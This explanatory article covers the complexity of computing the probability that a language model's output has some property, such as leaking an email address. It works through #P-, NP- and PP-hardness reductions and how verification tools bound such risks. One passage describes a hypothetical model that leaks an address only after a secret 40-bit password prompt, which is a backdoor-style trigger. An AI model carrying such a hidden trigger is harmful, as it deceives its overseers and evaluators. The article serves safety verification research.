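# How hard it is to compute what a language model will output

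## What does it mean to verify what a language model will output?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. To write a reply, the software behind a chatbot or coding assistant draws a next piece at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. One prompt can therefore lead to a great many replies, some likely and most very unlikely. Verifying a model's output means establishing something about all of these possible replies, usually the probability that the reply to a given prompt has some property, such as containing a private email address or a known security flaw.

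Each number that goes into this probability takes little computation to obtain, but adding them up is hard because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they need, includes many results about sums of this kind. Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin, Richard Karp and Leslie Valiant laid much of its groundwork in the 1970s, for problems about logic and graphs, and most of it applies to language models with little change.

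### From next tokens to whole outputs

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, defines the probability of a text as the product of its next-token probabilities, each given the tokens before it:

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, including the probability of stopping at the end. Every factor is also implicitly conditioned on the prompt. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024), a set of course notes, gives the example of the two-word text "The best". The model gives "The" a probability of 0.04 as the opening word, "best" 0.13 after "The", and stopping 0.22 after "The best",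 so the whole text has probability 0.04 · 0.13 · 0.22 = 0.001144.

The factor for stopping is the probability of the end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary entry that halts generation when the model generates it. Many papers leave this factor out of the formula, which changes what the product means. Without it, the product is 0.0052, the total probability of all outputs that *begin* with "The best".

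The chain rule doesn't guarantee that the end-of-sequence token ever comes up. Cotterell and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose first toss is fair. If it lands heads, every later toss is also heads. If it lands tails, each further step is either another tails or the end of the sequence, with equal probability. Every next-step distribution is valid, but the finite sequences have a total probability of only 1/2, because the endless run of heads has the other 1/2. In practice, developers cap the length at L tokens and treat an output that reaches the cap as complete. The set of complete outputs is then finite, and their probabilities add up to 1.

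A forward pass is one evaluation of the model on a prefix, which returns the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It is the usual unit of computation. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a program that verifies language models, counts forward passes because the count does not depend on the hardware or software used to run the model.

A property is a yes-or-no test on a complete output (some papers call it an oracle). Write E for the set of outputs that pass the test. The event probability is then

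P(E) = Σ P(x), summed over all complete outputs x in E.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and outputs capped at 20 tokens, about a sentence of English, there are roughly 50,000²⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁹³, complete outputs. A machine that added a billion billion terms a second, one term per output, would need about 10⁷⁶ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Even if only one output in a billion has the property being checked, about 10⁸⁵ terms remain. Raising the cap by one token multiplies the number of outputs by about 50,000.

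Even a very simple property can require an enormous sum. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a text that ends in the word "love". An autoregressive model gives the probability of "love" after any one beginning, but the probability that the text ends in "love" is a sum over every possible beginning. The sum is long because the model's predictions depend on earlier tokens, which is also why these models are good at language. If the model treated each position as independent of the others, the answer would be a single number to look up.

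### Sampling, scoring and summing

The verification problem is to add up the probabilities of all outputs that have a given property. It differs from sampling an output and from scoring one, each of which takes at most L forward passes for an output of up to L tokens. Sampling means drawing one token after another, and scoring means multiplying the probabilities of a given output's tokens.

Sampling and scoring together give only part of the sum. If someone draws a few thousand outputs, scores each distinct one and runs the test on it, they know exactly how much probability those outputs account for and how it divides between passing and failing. They don't know how the remaining probability divides, and for long outputs the remainder may be nearly all of the total.

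The sum also arises when generating text that must meet a constraint. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, consider requests such as a line of verse with exactly twelve syllables. To sample such lines with the correct probabilities, a program would need an event probability at every step for each candidate next token, namely the probability that the line will end up with twelve syllables if it continues with that token. Practical systems use heuristics instead, and Pachet and Roy point to this when they discuss why models so often miss the metre by one syllable. They also prove that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard (explained below), even for a property as simple as "the output has exactly L tokens".

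Scoring is easy for a sequence of tokens but not for a string of characters, which usually has many tokenisations. Llama 2 normally receives the word "Tokens" as "Tok" + "ens", but "Tok" + "en" + "s" also spells it, and there are 52 ways in all. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to tokenise their own abstract, and they prove that computing the total probability of a string over all its tokenisations is #P-hard. This hardly mattered in their experiments, because the standard tokenisation nearly always had almost all of the probability. One exception was "Hypnopaturist", for which the standard tokenisation had 0.04 per cent of the total and another had 99.5 per cent. In what follows, an output is a sequence of tokens, and a property such as "contains this address" covers every tokenisation that spells the address.

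### What "hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. This is a worst-case standard because the bound has to hold for every input of size n, so a problem can fail it and still be easy on most inputs that come up in practice.

The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability. A logical formula joins variables, each true or false, with "and", "or" and "not", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a textbook, give the formula

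(u₁ and u₂) or (u₂ and u₃) or (u₃ and u₁),

which is true whenever at least two of the three variables are. With three variables one can try all eight assignments. With 300 one cannot, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

Checking a proposed assignment, however, is fast. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without a certificate.

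A reduction from problem B to problem C is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of B into an instance of C with the same answer, so any fast algorithm for C also gives a fast algorithm for B. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Around 1971, Cook and Levin independently showed that satisfiability is NP-hard, so reducing satisfiability to a new problem proves that the new problem is NP-hard too.

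Computing an event's probability requires counting as well as deciding. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the functions that count certificates. Its best-known member, #SAT, counts the assignments that satisfy a formula, of which the formula above has four. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since the count shows whether any certificate exists, and it can be much harder. A program can tell in linear time whether a network of one-way links contains a cycle, but Arora and Barak prove that if a program could *count* in polynomial time the cycles that visit no point twice, then P would equal NP. Similarly, a tester may find an output with some property on the first attempt and still have no way to compute how probable such outputs are.

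If each variable of the formula is set by a fair coin flip, the probability that the formula is true is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, here 4/8. So an algorithm that computes such probabilities exactly also solves #SAT.

Instead of computing the exact probability, one could decide only whether it is at least one half. Problems of this type belong to the class PP, where the task is to decide whether at least half of all candidate certificates pass the check. This simplifies the problem less than it seems to, because all PP problems have polynomial-time algorithms if and only if all #P functions do, as Arora and Barak explain.

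All of these labels are conditional, because nobody has proved that P differs from NP, though most researchers believe it. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, calls the proof the field's most important result of the year so far and notes that it is still unknown whether #P functions have polynomial-time algorithms. A "hard" problem also does not necessarily take exponential time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent,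 and that the VP ≠ VNP proof raised it to 96.

Hardness is meaningful only for a family of inputs that grows without limit. For one particular model, prompt, property and cap L, the event probability is a single number, and some very short program prints it instantly, even if nobody knows which one, so the problem is technically trivial. Pachet and Roy therefore make the description of the model part of the input. They require the description to be of polynomial size, and each next-token probability to be exactly computable in polynomial time from the description and the prefix. The second condition keeps the forward pass efficient, so any remaining difficulty comes from the sum. Running time is measured against the value of L, not its number of digits, because writing out an output can take L steps. A hardness theorem for such a family means that no polynomial-time algorithm handles every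 model in it unless P = NP, though any given trained model might still be one of the easy ones.

### How good an answer has to be

An estimate of P(E) can be close to the truth in two senses. Suppose the true probability that a reply leaks an address is 0.0003.

- Additive error is a fixed distance. With an additive error of 0.01, every estimate from 0 to 0.0103 is acceptable, including the estimate that the model never leaks.
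- Relative error is a fixed percentage of the true value. With a relative error of 10 per cent, the estimate has to lie between 0.00027 and 0.00033.

If a million users send the prompt each day, the model leaks about 300 addresses a day. The additive guarantee allows anything from 0 to 10,300 leaks a day, while the relative guarantee allows only 270 to 330. For rare events, an additive guarantee is therefore useful only when its error is smaller than the event's probability.

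With relative error, it matters whether one estimates the probability of the bad event or of its absence. The probability of *not* leaking is 0.9997, and an estimate of it with a relative error of 1 per cent could be off by about 0.01, which is far more than the 0.0003 probability of a leak. With additive error the choice doesn't matter, because subtracting either estimate from 1 gives the other with the same error.

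When an exact count is out of reach, the best one can reasonably hope for is a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS). This is a randomised algorithm that estimates the count to within any chosen relative error, with a small chance of failure, in time polynomial in the input size and in one over the error. Some #P-hard problems have an FPRAS, but Arora and Barak note that for others, even estimating the count to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

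Verification results can differ in how certain they are, as well as in the size of their error. The strongest possible result is the exact value of P(E), which an algorithm can compute for some restricted models, including weighted automata (finite-state machines with a weight on each transition).

Short of that, a verifier might want a sound bound, a limit on P(E) that holds with certainty. Suppose the verifier has examined outputs with a combined probability of 0.90, and the ones with the property have a combined probability of 0.02. The unexamined 0.10 might all have the property or all lack it, so P(E) lies between 0.02 and 0.12. Examining more outputs can only narrow this range. A rough range is often enough, because the verifier only needs to know whether P(E) is above or below some threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, the verifier could stop here, but if it were 0.05, they would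 have to examine more outputs.

A statistical interval gives a weaker guarantee but usually takes far less computation. If none of 1,000 independently drawn outputs has the property, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its probability, P(E), is below 0.003. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the procedure is. If P(E) is actually 0.003 or more, up to one run in twenty will lead to the wrong conclusion that it is lower. Two runs on the same model can also give different results.

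Wadhwa and colleagues combined the two kinds of guarantee. They computed sound bounds for each of 300 prompts drawn at random from a large collection of adversarial ones, and then a statistical interval for the whole collection. For each of the five models they examined, they found with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the prompts in the collection give the model a more than 10 per cent chance of outputting a leaked address. The bound for each sampled prompt is certain, but the 42 per cent figure is not, because it depends on which 300 prompts were drawn.

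### The test is fixed in advance

All of this assumes that we already have the property in the form of a fixed, deterministic test that depends only on the text of the output. Wadhwa and colleagues use three such tests. Their privacy test checks whether the output contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. Their code test applies a set of rules for insecure C and C++. Their toxicity test runs a classifier called Detoxify and counts a reply as toxic if it, or any beginning of it, scores 0.5 or more.

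These tests only approximate harm. A plain search for an email address will miss a reply that writes "at" and "dot" in words, and a classifier will flag some harmless replies and miss some harmful ones. If a verifier uses Detoxify to prove that the probability of a toxic reply is below 0.01, it has bounded the probability that Detoxify scores a reply as toxic, whether or not the score is right. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every guarantee is relative to the chosen test. They add that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same tests and have the same weakness. Even the exact value of P(E) would not show whether a test captures what people mean by "harmful".

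## Why is the exact probability of an output property hard to compute?

The exact probability of an output property can be hard to compute even when the property is trivial to test and every forward pass is fast. Pachet and Roy prove this by turning any logical formula into an autoregressive model that writes out a random assignment of the variables and stops early if the assignment satisfies the formula. The probability of an early stop gives the number of satisfying assignments.

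### From a formula to a model

We start with a formula φ that has m variables and is written as a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins some variables or their negations with "or". The model built from φ has five tokens: 0, 1, two fillers b₀ and b₁, and the end-of-sequence token. It generates text as follows.

1. For each of the first m tokens, 0 and 1 have probability 1/2 each, whatever came before. All 2ᵐ bit strings are equally likely, and each one is an assignment of the variables.
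2. At token m+1, the program that computes the next-token probabilities substitutes the m bits into φ. If φ comes out true, the end-of-sequence token has probability 1.
3. If φ comes out false, b₀ and b₁ have probability 1/2 each, and the output ends right after either of them.

Each satisfying assignment gives one complete output with m+1 tokens (counting the end-of-sequence token) and probability 1/2ᵐ. All other outputs have m+2 tokens. So

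P(the output has exactly m+1 tokens) = (number of satisfying assignments of φ) / 2ᵐ.

Anyone who knows this probability can multiply it by 2ᵐ and read off the count. Building the model from the formula takes polynomial time, and so does each next-token probability, because evaluating a formula on a given assignment takes a single pass over it. A polynomial-time algorithm for event probabilities would therefore solve #SAT in polynomial time, which makes the problem #P-hard. (One filler would be enough for this argument. Pachet and Roy use two because the same model then also shows that finding the most probable output is hard.)

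For a small example, let φ be (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃). The model writes three bits and then stops or continues:

| Bits x₁x₂x₃ | x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ or x₃ | Tokens in the output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | false | true | 5 | 1/8 |
| 001 | false | true | 5 | 1/8 |
| 010 | true | true | 4 | 1/8 |
| 011 | true | true | 4 | 1/8 |
| 100 | true | false | 5 | 1/8 |
| 101 | true | true | 4 | 1/8 |
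| 110 | true | false | 5 | 1/8 |
| 111 | true | true | 4 | 1/8 |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy φ, so the output has exactly four tokens with probability 4/8 = 0.5.

With three variables, the probability is always a multiple of 1/8, so a fairly rough estimate is enough to identify the count. But with 300 variables, the probabilities for consecutive counts differ by only 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. The proof therefore requires an answer accurate to about 300 binary digits, and it doesn't show whether a rougher answer would be easier to compute.

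The same argument works for many properties other than length. If the model prints a particular email address in place of the fillers, the probability that the output contains the address is 1 minus the same fraction, so computing it is #P-hard too. The argument also works for a single fixed model that reads the formula from its prompt and then behaves as above. In that case, the input that grows is the prompt instead of the model's description.

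The problem is also usually no harder than counting. Suppose that every next-token probability is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ for some fixed k, and that the test for the property runs in polynomial time. A sampler can then choose each token with k coin flips, or kL flips for an output of up to L tokens. P(E) is the number of flip sequences that lead to an output with the property, divided by 2ᵏᴸ. A program can check each sequence quickly by running the sampler and then the test, so the number of sequences that pass is a #P function.

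### Why there is no shortcut through a small table

Checking whether an output has exactly L tokens requires only a counter, and each step of the model takes little computation. The exact probability of that length is hard to compute because of how the model's next token depends on the earlier ones.

Compare a Markov chain, a model in which the next token depends only on the one before it. To find the probability that its output has a given length, a program can keep a table with one entry for each token a: the total probability, αₜ(a), of all prefixes of t tokens that end in a. The next table follows from the current one:

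αₜ₊₁(b) = Σ αₜ(a) · P(b | a), summed over all tokens a.

The method works because all prefixes that end in the same token have the same probabilities for what follows, so the program can group them. With V tokens in the vocabulary, this takes V² multiplications a step. For a five-token vocabulary and an output of 301 tokens, that is about 7,500 multiplications, even though the number of possible outputs is astronomical.

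In the model built from a formula, two prefixes have the same future only if they leave the same conditions on the remaining variables. In the example above, three table entries cover four prefixes, because the formula is already false after 00, already true after 01, and depends only on x₃ after either 10 or 11. But if a formula on 2k variables requires the second half of the bits to repeat the first half, each of the 2ᵏ possible first halves needs a different continuation, so each needs its own entry. For k = 150, the table would need about 10⁴⁵ entries.

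That formula is nevertheless easy to count. Each first half has exactly one matching second half, so the probability is 1/2ᵏ. A huge table therefore doesn't prove that a sum is hard, since a pattern may make the table unnecessary. #P-hardness is a stronger result because it covers every possible shortcut. An algorithm that found a usable pattern in every formula would solve #SAT.

The difficulty can also come from the property. Suppose the model writes m independent fair bits and stops, and the property is that the bits satisfy φ. The probability is again the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, even though the model is very simple. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* distinguishes these two sources of hardness, a lack of structure in the distribution and a lack of structure in the constraint, and notes that a constraint computed by a single artificial neuron is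 enough to cause the second kind. The neuron outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. On fair bits, the probability that it outputs 1 depends on how many subsets of the weights add up to more than the threshold, and counting those subsets is #P-hard.

### An older result about Bayesian networks

Researchers in probabilistic inference encountered this problem decades before large language models. *Semantic Probabilistic Control* cites Dan Roth's 1993 work on Bayesian networks to support its claim that computing the probability that a text ends in "love" is intractable. In a Bayesian network, each variable has a small table of probabilities that depends on a few other variables, called its parents, with no circular dependencies. Roth showed that computing the probability of a single variable in such a network is #P-hard.

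The proof can use almost the same construction. Each variable of the formula becomes a coin flip. Each clause becomes a variable whose parents are the variables that occur in it, and a chain of further variables combines the clauses with "and", one at a time. The last variable in the chain is true exactly when the formula is true.

A network becomes an autoregressive model if we write out the values of its variables in order, with each variable after its parents. For the example formula, each text has six tokens: the bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, the values of the two clauses, and the value of the whole formula. The assignment 101 gives the text 101111, and 100 gives 100100. The probability that the text ends in 1 is 4/8, as before.

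In Pachet and Roy's proof, the program reads the whole assignment in a single step. In this version, no token has to depend on more than three earlier ones, because #SAT remains #P-hard when every clause has at most three variables. So the sum can be hard to compute even if each next-token rule is a tiny table. This hardness depends on allowing those few earlier tokens to be arbitrarily far back. If each token depended only on the three tokens immediately before it, a table with V³ entries would be enough to compute the sum, or eight entries for a text of zeros and ones.

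### What changes without a length cap

Every output in these constructions ends after a known number of tokens. Without a cap on length, P(E) is a sum over infinitely many outputs.

The infinite sum causes little extra trouble if we have a good bound on the probability of long outputs. Suppose the end-of-sequence token has probability at least 0.01 at every step. The chance that an output runs for more than n tokens is then at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 0.001 at n = 688. A verifier can therefore cap outputs at 688 tokens and add 0.001 to its error bound. If the model stops with probability 1 but nobody knows how fast, a program can still list outputs until they account for 99.9 per cent of the probability. The program will eventually finish, but nobody can say in advance when.

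If the model is not guaranteed to stop, the problem can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in any amount of time. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly for every program. Any program M can be turned into a language model that, given a prefix of n tokens, runs M for n steps. If M has finished by then, the model assigns probability 1 to the end-of-sequence token, and otherwise it assigns probability 1 to the token 0.

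Each next-token probability still takes only polynomial time to compute. But the model produces a finite output with probability 1 if M halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that estimated this probability to within 0.4 would therefore solve the halting problem, so without a cap on output length, even a rough estimate is impossible in general. With a cap, a program can in principle go through all the outputs, but computing the sum is still #P-hard.

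### What the hardness assumes

The proof by reduction from #SAT does not rely on any conjecture. Only the further claim that no polynomial-time algorithm exists requires an assumption, which is that some #P functions cannot be computed in polynomial time. This would follow from P ≠ NP, since counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Nobody has proved the converse, so exact counting might still be hard even if P = NP.

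Seinosuke Toda gave further evidence that counting is harder than NP by proving that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P, as Lance Fortnow recalls on Computational Complexity. The hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as whether there is a prompt of at most 100 tokens for which every possible reply passes the test. A polynomial-time algorithm for event probabilities could be used to answer all such questions in polynomial time.

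P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The case for P ≠ NP is informal. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes among its reasons that many people have looked for a fast satisfiability algorithm and failed. Another reason, which its author finds more compelling, is that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy.

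Failed attempts are weaker evidence than they looked two years ago, since many researchers had also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis before its refutation in October 2026. That refutation bears directly on counting. OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables and a fixed maximum clause length, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also gives a counting algorithm. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is a polynomial factor times

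2 to the power O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

This grows more slowly than any exponential 2ᶜⁿ with a fixed c > 0, but much faster than any polynomial, so the meaning of #P-hardness doesn't change.

The new algorithm makes no difference in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the version with the best running time tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The algorithm also doesn't carry over well to other problems. Fortnow points out that it brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into a formula adds too many variables. The same would happen with a language model, because a formula describing a forward pass would need variables for the intermediate results of billions of arithmetic operations, far more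 than the number of coin flips in the sampling process.

### VP, VNP and what they imply for counting

The strongest recent evidence that sums of this kind are hard is from algebra: Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. Both proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, has the same terms but gives half of them a minus sign, and it is easy to compute even for large tables. Valiant proved in 1979 that the permanent is #P-hard, even if all the entries are 0 or 1.

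The probability of an output property can equal the permanent of a table of numbers. Suppose a model writes n tokens, and token j appears at position i with probability aᵢⱼ, independently of the other positions. A filler token takes the remaining probability at each position. The probability that the output contains each of the tokens 1 to n exactly once is then the permanent of the table of aᵢⱼ. For example, if n = 2 and the rows are (0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the output is "1 2" with probability 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.30 and "2 1" with probability 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.12, so the probability that it contains both tokens is 0.42.

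An algebraic circuit is a calculation that starts from variables and constants and uses only additions and multiplications, with free reuse of intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute, provided that the number of variables and the degree are also polynomial. VNP contains sums of the form

f(x) = Σ g(x, e), over all 2ᵐ settings of m bits e,

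where g is in VP and m is polynomial in the size of the problem. Like an event probability, f is a sum of exponentially many terms that are each cheap to compute. Valiant showed that the permanent is the hardest member of VNP (except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0), so VP ≠ VNP means that no circuits of polynomial size compute it.

Anthropic proved that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs at least 2 to the power Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson notes that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. Anthropic's lower bound grows faster than every polynomial, but only slightly. Without the constant hidden in the Ω, it equals n to the power (log n)^(1/3), and with logarithms to base 2 that exponent reaches 10 only when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. *Exponential lower bound via exponential sums* (2026), written before the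 proofs, noted that VP could differ from VNP even if circuits of less than exponential size existed.

This gives a hardness result for language models that depends on no unproved assumption. Suppose a verifier uses the next-token probabilities to compute the probability that the output contains each token exactly once. If it uses only a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications for each n, the number of operations must grow faster than any polynomial in n, even though the tokens at different positions are independent.

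Real programs can do more than add and multiply. They can also inspect a number's digits and use them to decide what to do next, and the proofs don't rule out a fast algorithm that does this. Quanta's summary, that the permanent is impossible to compute in polynomial time, is therefore too strong. According to Fortnow, the corresponding statement about ordinary computation would be that circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates with polynomial size and a depth of order (log n)² cannot compute all #P functions. VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this statement, which is weaker than the claim that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits of any depth.

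He also gives an example of how much the two settings can differ. Deciding whether a list of "or" clauses can all be true together is NP-complete. The algebraic counterpart, deciding whether a circuit in VP computes anything other than the zero polynomial, is easy with random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at a random point.

The implication holds in the other direction. Bürgisser (2026), in *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent*, explains it for algebraic circuits whose only constants are 0 and 1. Ordinary logic circuits can simulate such a circuit efficiently by computing modulo a prime, which keeps the numbers small. If everything in the corresponding version of VNP had polynomial-size circuits of this kind, then every #P function, including the counts behind event probabilities, would have polynomial-size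 logic circuits. The November proofs rule out this way of counting exactly and quickly, but they don't rule out others.

Experts disagree about how soon the remaining question, P versus NP, might be settled. Fortnow thinks it is still far out of reach because the new proof provides no technique for dealing with the full power of ordinary computation. Aaronson thinks a proof could follow soon but doesn't give a date.

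## How does the difficulty change with the question asked?

A verifier may only need to know whether a bad output is possible, or whether its probability is above some limit, rather than the exact probability. If users can type any prompt, the verifier may need an answer that covers every prompt instead of just one. These questions fall into different complexity classes, and almost all of them can be classified using the model built from a formula φ. That model writes a random assignment of m variables and stops early, at token m+1, if the assignment satisfies φ. In the proofs below, an early stop is the bad output.

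### Whether a bad output can occur

Deciding whether P(E) is greater than zero is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a bad output serves as a certificate, which a program can check by computing the output's probability to confirm that it is positive and then running the test on the output. The problem is NP-hard because the model built from φ can stop early if and only if φ has a satisfying assignment.

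Deciding whether it is *certain* that no bad output will occur is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "no" answer has a short certificate, which here is a single bad output. Nobody knows a general short certificate for "yes" answers. A tester who finds a leak can therefore prove it by showing the output, but a long search that finds nothing gives no comparable proof that the model is safe.

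Most trained models can produce any sequence of tokens, because their last step, the softmax function, gives every token a positive probability. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning can therefore never remove an output completely. For these models, asking whether an output with a given property is possible amounts to asking whether any text has that property, and even that can be hard to decide. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that writes D fair bits. Each position is assigned a whole number, and an output has the property if the numbers at the positions with a 1 add up to a given total. Checking one output takes only simple addition, but finding an output that passes is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

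A more useful question is whether any bad output has a probability of at least τ. This is NP-complete by the same argument as before, since every satisfying assignment of φ gives an output with probability 1/2ᵐ, and we can set τ to that value.

Botta and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds whether or not P equals NP, for a verifier who can run the model but not inspect its weights. In their proof, the model writes D−1 fair bits and then a last bit that makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret sequence of D−1 bits, when the last bit makes the number even. To find an output with an even number of 1s, the verifier must find the secret sequence, and a forward pass on any other prefix only rules out that prefix. The expected number of forward passes is on the order of 2ᴰ⁻¹, or about 10³⁰ for D = 101.

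### The most probable output

Pachet and Roy prove that finding a model's single most probable output is NP-hard, and this proof is why they need two fillers. An assignment that satisfies φ leads to one output with probability 1/2ᵐ. Any other assignment leads to two outputs, one for each filler, each with half that probability. For the three-variable formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), these probabilities are 1/8 and 1/16. The most probable output therefore contains a satisfying assignment if there is one, so a quick check of that output shows whether φ is satisfiable.

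It is NP-hard even to find an output whose probability is within a factor of a million of the maximum. If the model writes 20 random filler bits after a failed assignment, an output with a satisfying assignment becomes 2²⁰ times as probable as one with a failed assignment, instead of twice as probable.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, is fast but can produce an output far less probable than the most probable one. Suppose a model's first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4. Ten endings are equally likely after "A", but only one is possible after "B". Greedy decoding picks "A" and produces an output with probability 0.06, although the output that starts with "B" has probability 0.4.

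### Whether the probability exceeds a threshold

Deciding whether P(E) is greater than 1/2 is PP-complete. It is PP-hard because the model built from φ stops early with probability above 1/2 exactly when more than half of all assignments satisfy φ, and deciding whether they do is MAJSAT, the standard PP-complete problem. It is in PP because, for a sampler that runs on coin flips, P(E) is greater than 1/2 exactly when more than half of all flip sequences lead to a bad output.

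Lowering the threshold doesn't make the problem easier. If the threshold is 0.01, a model can run the construction with probability 0.02 and write a harmless text otherwise. This multiplies the probability of the bad output by 0.02, so its probability exceeds 0.01 exactly when the original probability exceeds 1/2. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use similar padding in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* to convert any other threshold into 1/2.

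One bad output does very little to prove that P(E) is above the threshold. A list of bad outputs whose probabilities add up to more than the threshold would prove it, but if each has probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, the list needs more than 2²⁹⁹ entries to pass 1/2. PP problems are about as hard as exact counting because answers to threshold questions can be used to find the exact value of P(E). In the same example, with 300 variables, P(E) has 2³⁰⁰ + 1 possible values, and repeated halving finds the right one in at most 301 questions.

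### Choosing the prompt

So far the prompt has been fixed, but an attacker can choose it. The question is then whether at least one prompt makes the bad event more probable than the threshold. Littman and colleagues studied the same structure in planning, where someone picks a sequence of actions with random effects and wants to reach a goal with sufficient probability. To analyse it, they defined E-MAJSAT, the problem of deciding, given a formula and a number k, whether the first k variables can be set so that more than half of the assignments to the remaining variables satisfy the formula.

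E-MAJSAT is complete for the class NPᴾᴾ. This class contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time if it can call a solver for PP problems, with each call counted as one step. The prompt question belongs to NPᴾᴾ because a prompt of polynomial length can be the certificate, and one call to the solver checks whether it works. To show that the question is also NPᴾᴾ-hard, let the prompt supply the first k bits of an assignment to φ, and let the model write the rest at random and stop early if the whole assignment satisfies φ. A prompt that pushes the probability of stopping early above 1/2 exists exactly when the answer to E-MAJSAT is yes.

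In the example formula, let the prompt set x₁ and x₂. The model then writes only x₃.

- After the prompt 00, it never stops early.
- After 01, it always does.
- After 10 or 11, it does so with probability 1/2.

At least one prompt exceeds the threshold of 1/2, so not every prompt stays within it. Deciding whether every prompt stays within the threshold is coNPᴾᴾ-complete, because a single prompt that exceeds it proves that the answer is "no".

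If the prompt is drawn at random, the question remains PP-complete as long as a program can draw the prompt with coin flips, because those flips are added to the ones for the reply. In the example, the average over the four prompts is (0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 1/2, the same as when the model writes all three bits itself. Littman and colleagues found the same pattern for plans that leave the order of some steps open. Deciding whether the plan's success probability exceeds a threshold is NPᴾᴾ-complete for the best order, coNPᴾᴾ-complete for the worst and PP-complete for the average.

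The average can be almost useless for judging the risk from an attacker, though. If a model always leaks an address after one particular 40-bit password and never otherwise, an attacker who knows the password gets the address every time, even though a random 40-bit prompt causes a leak with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹².

In a conversation, the user can also react to each reply before writing the next message. In planning, this corresponds to a plan that reacts to every random outcome. According to earlier work that Littman and colleagues cite, deciding whether a good enough plan of this kind exists is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is polynomial. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, so it includes all the classes above. The construction from φ also works here if the user and the model take turns setting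 the variables.

### Greedy decoding

This difficulty does not arise with greedy decoding and one fixed prompt. The model has only one possible output, so a verifier can run the model once, using at most L forward passes, and apply the test to that output.

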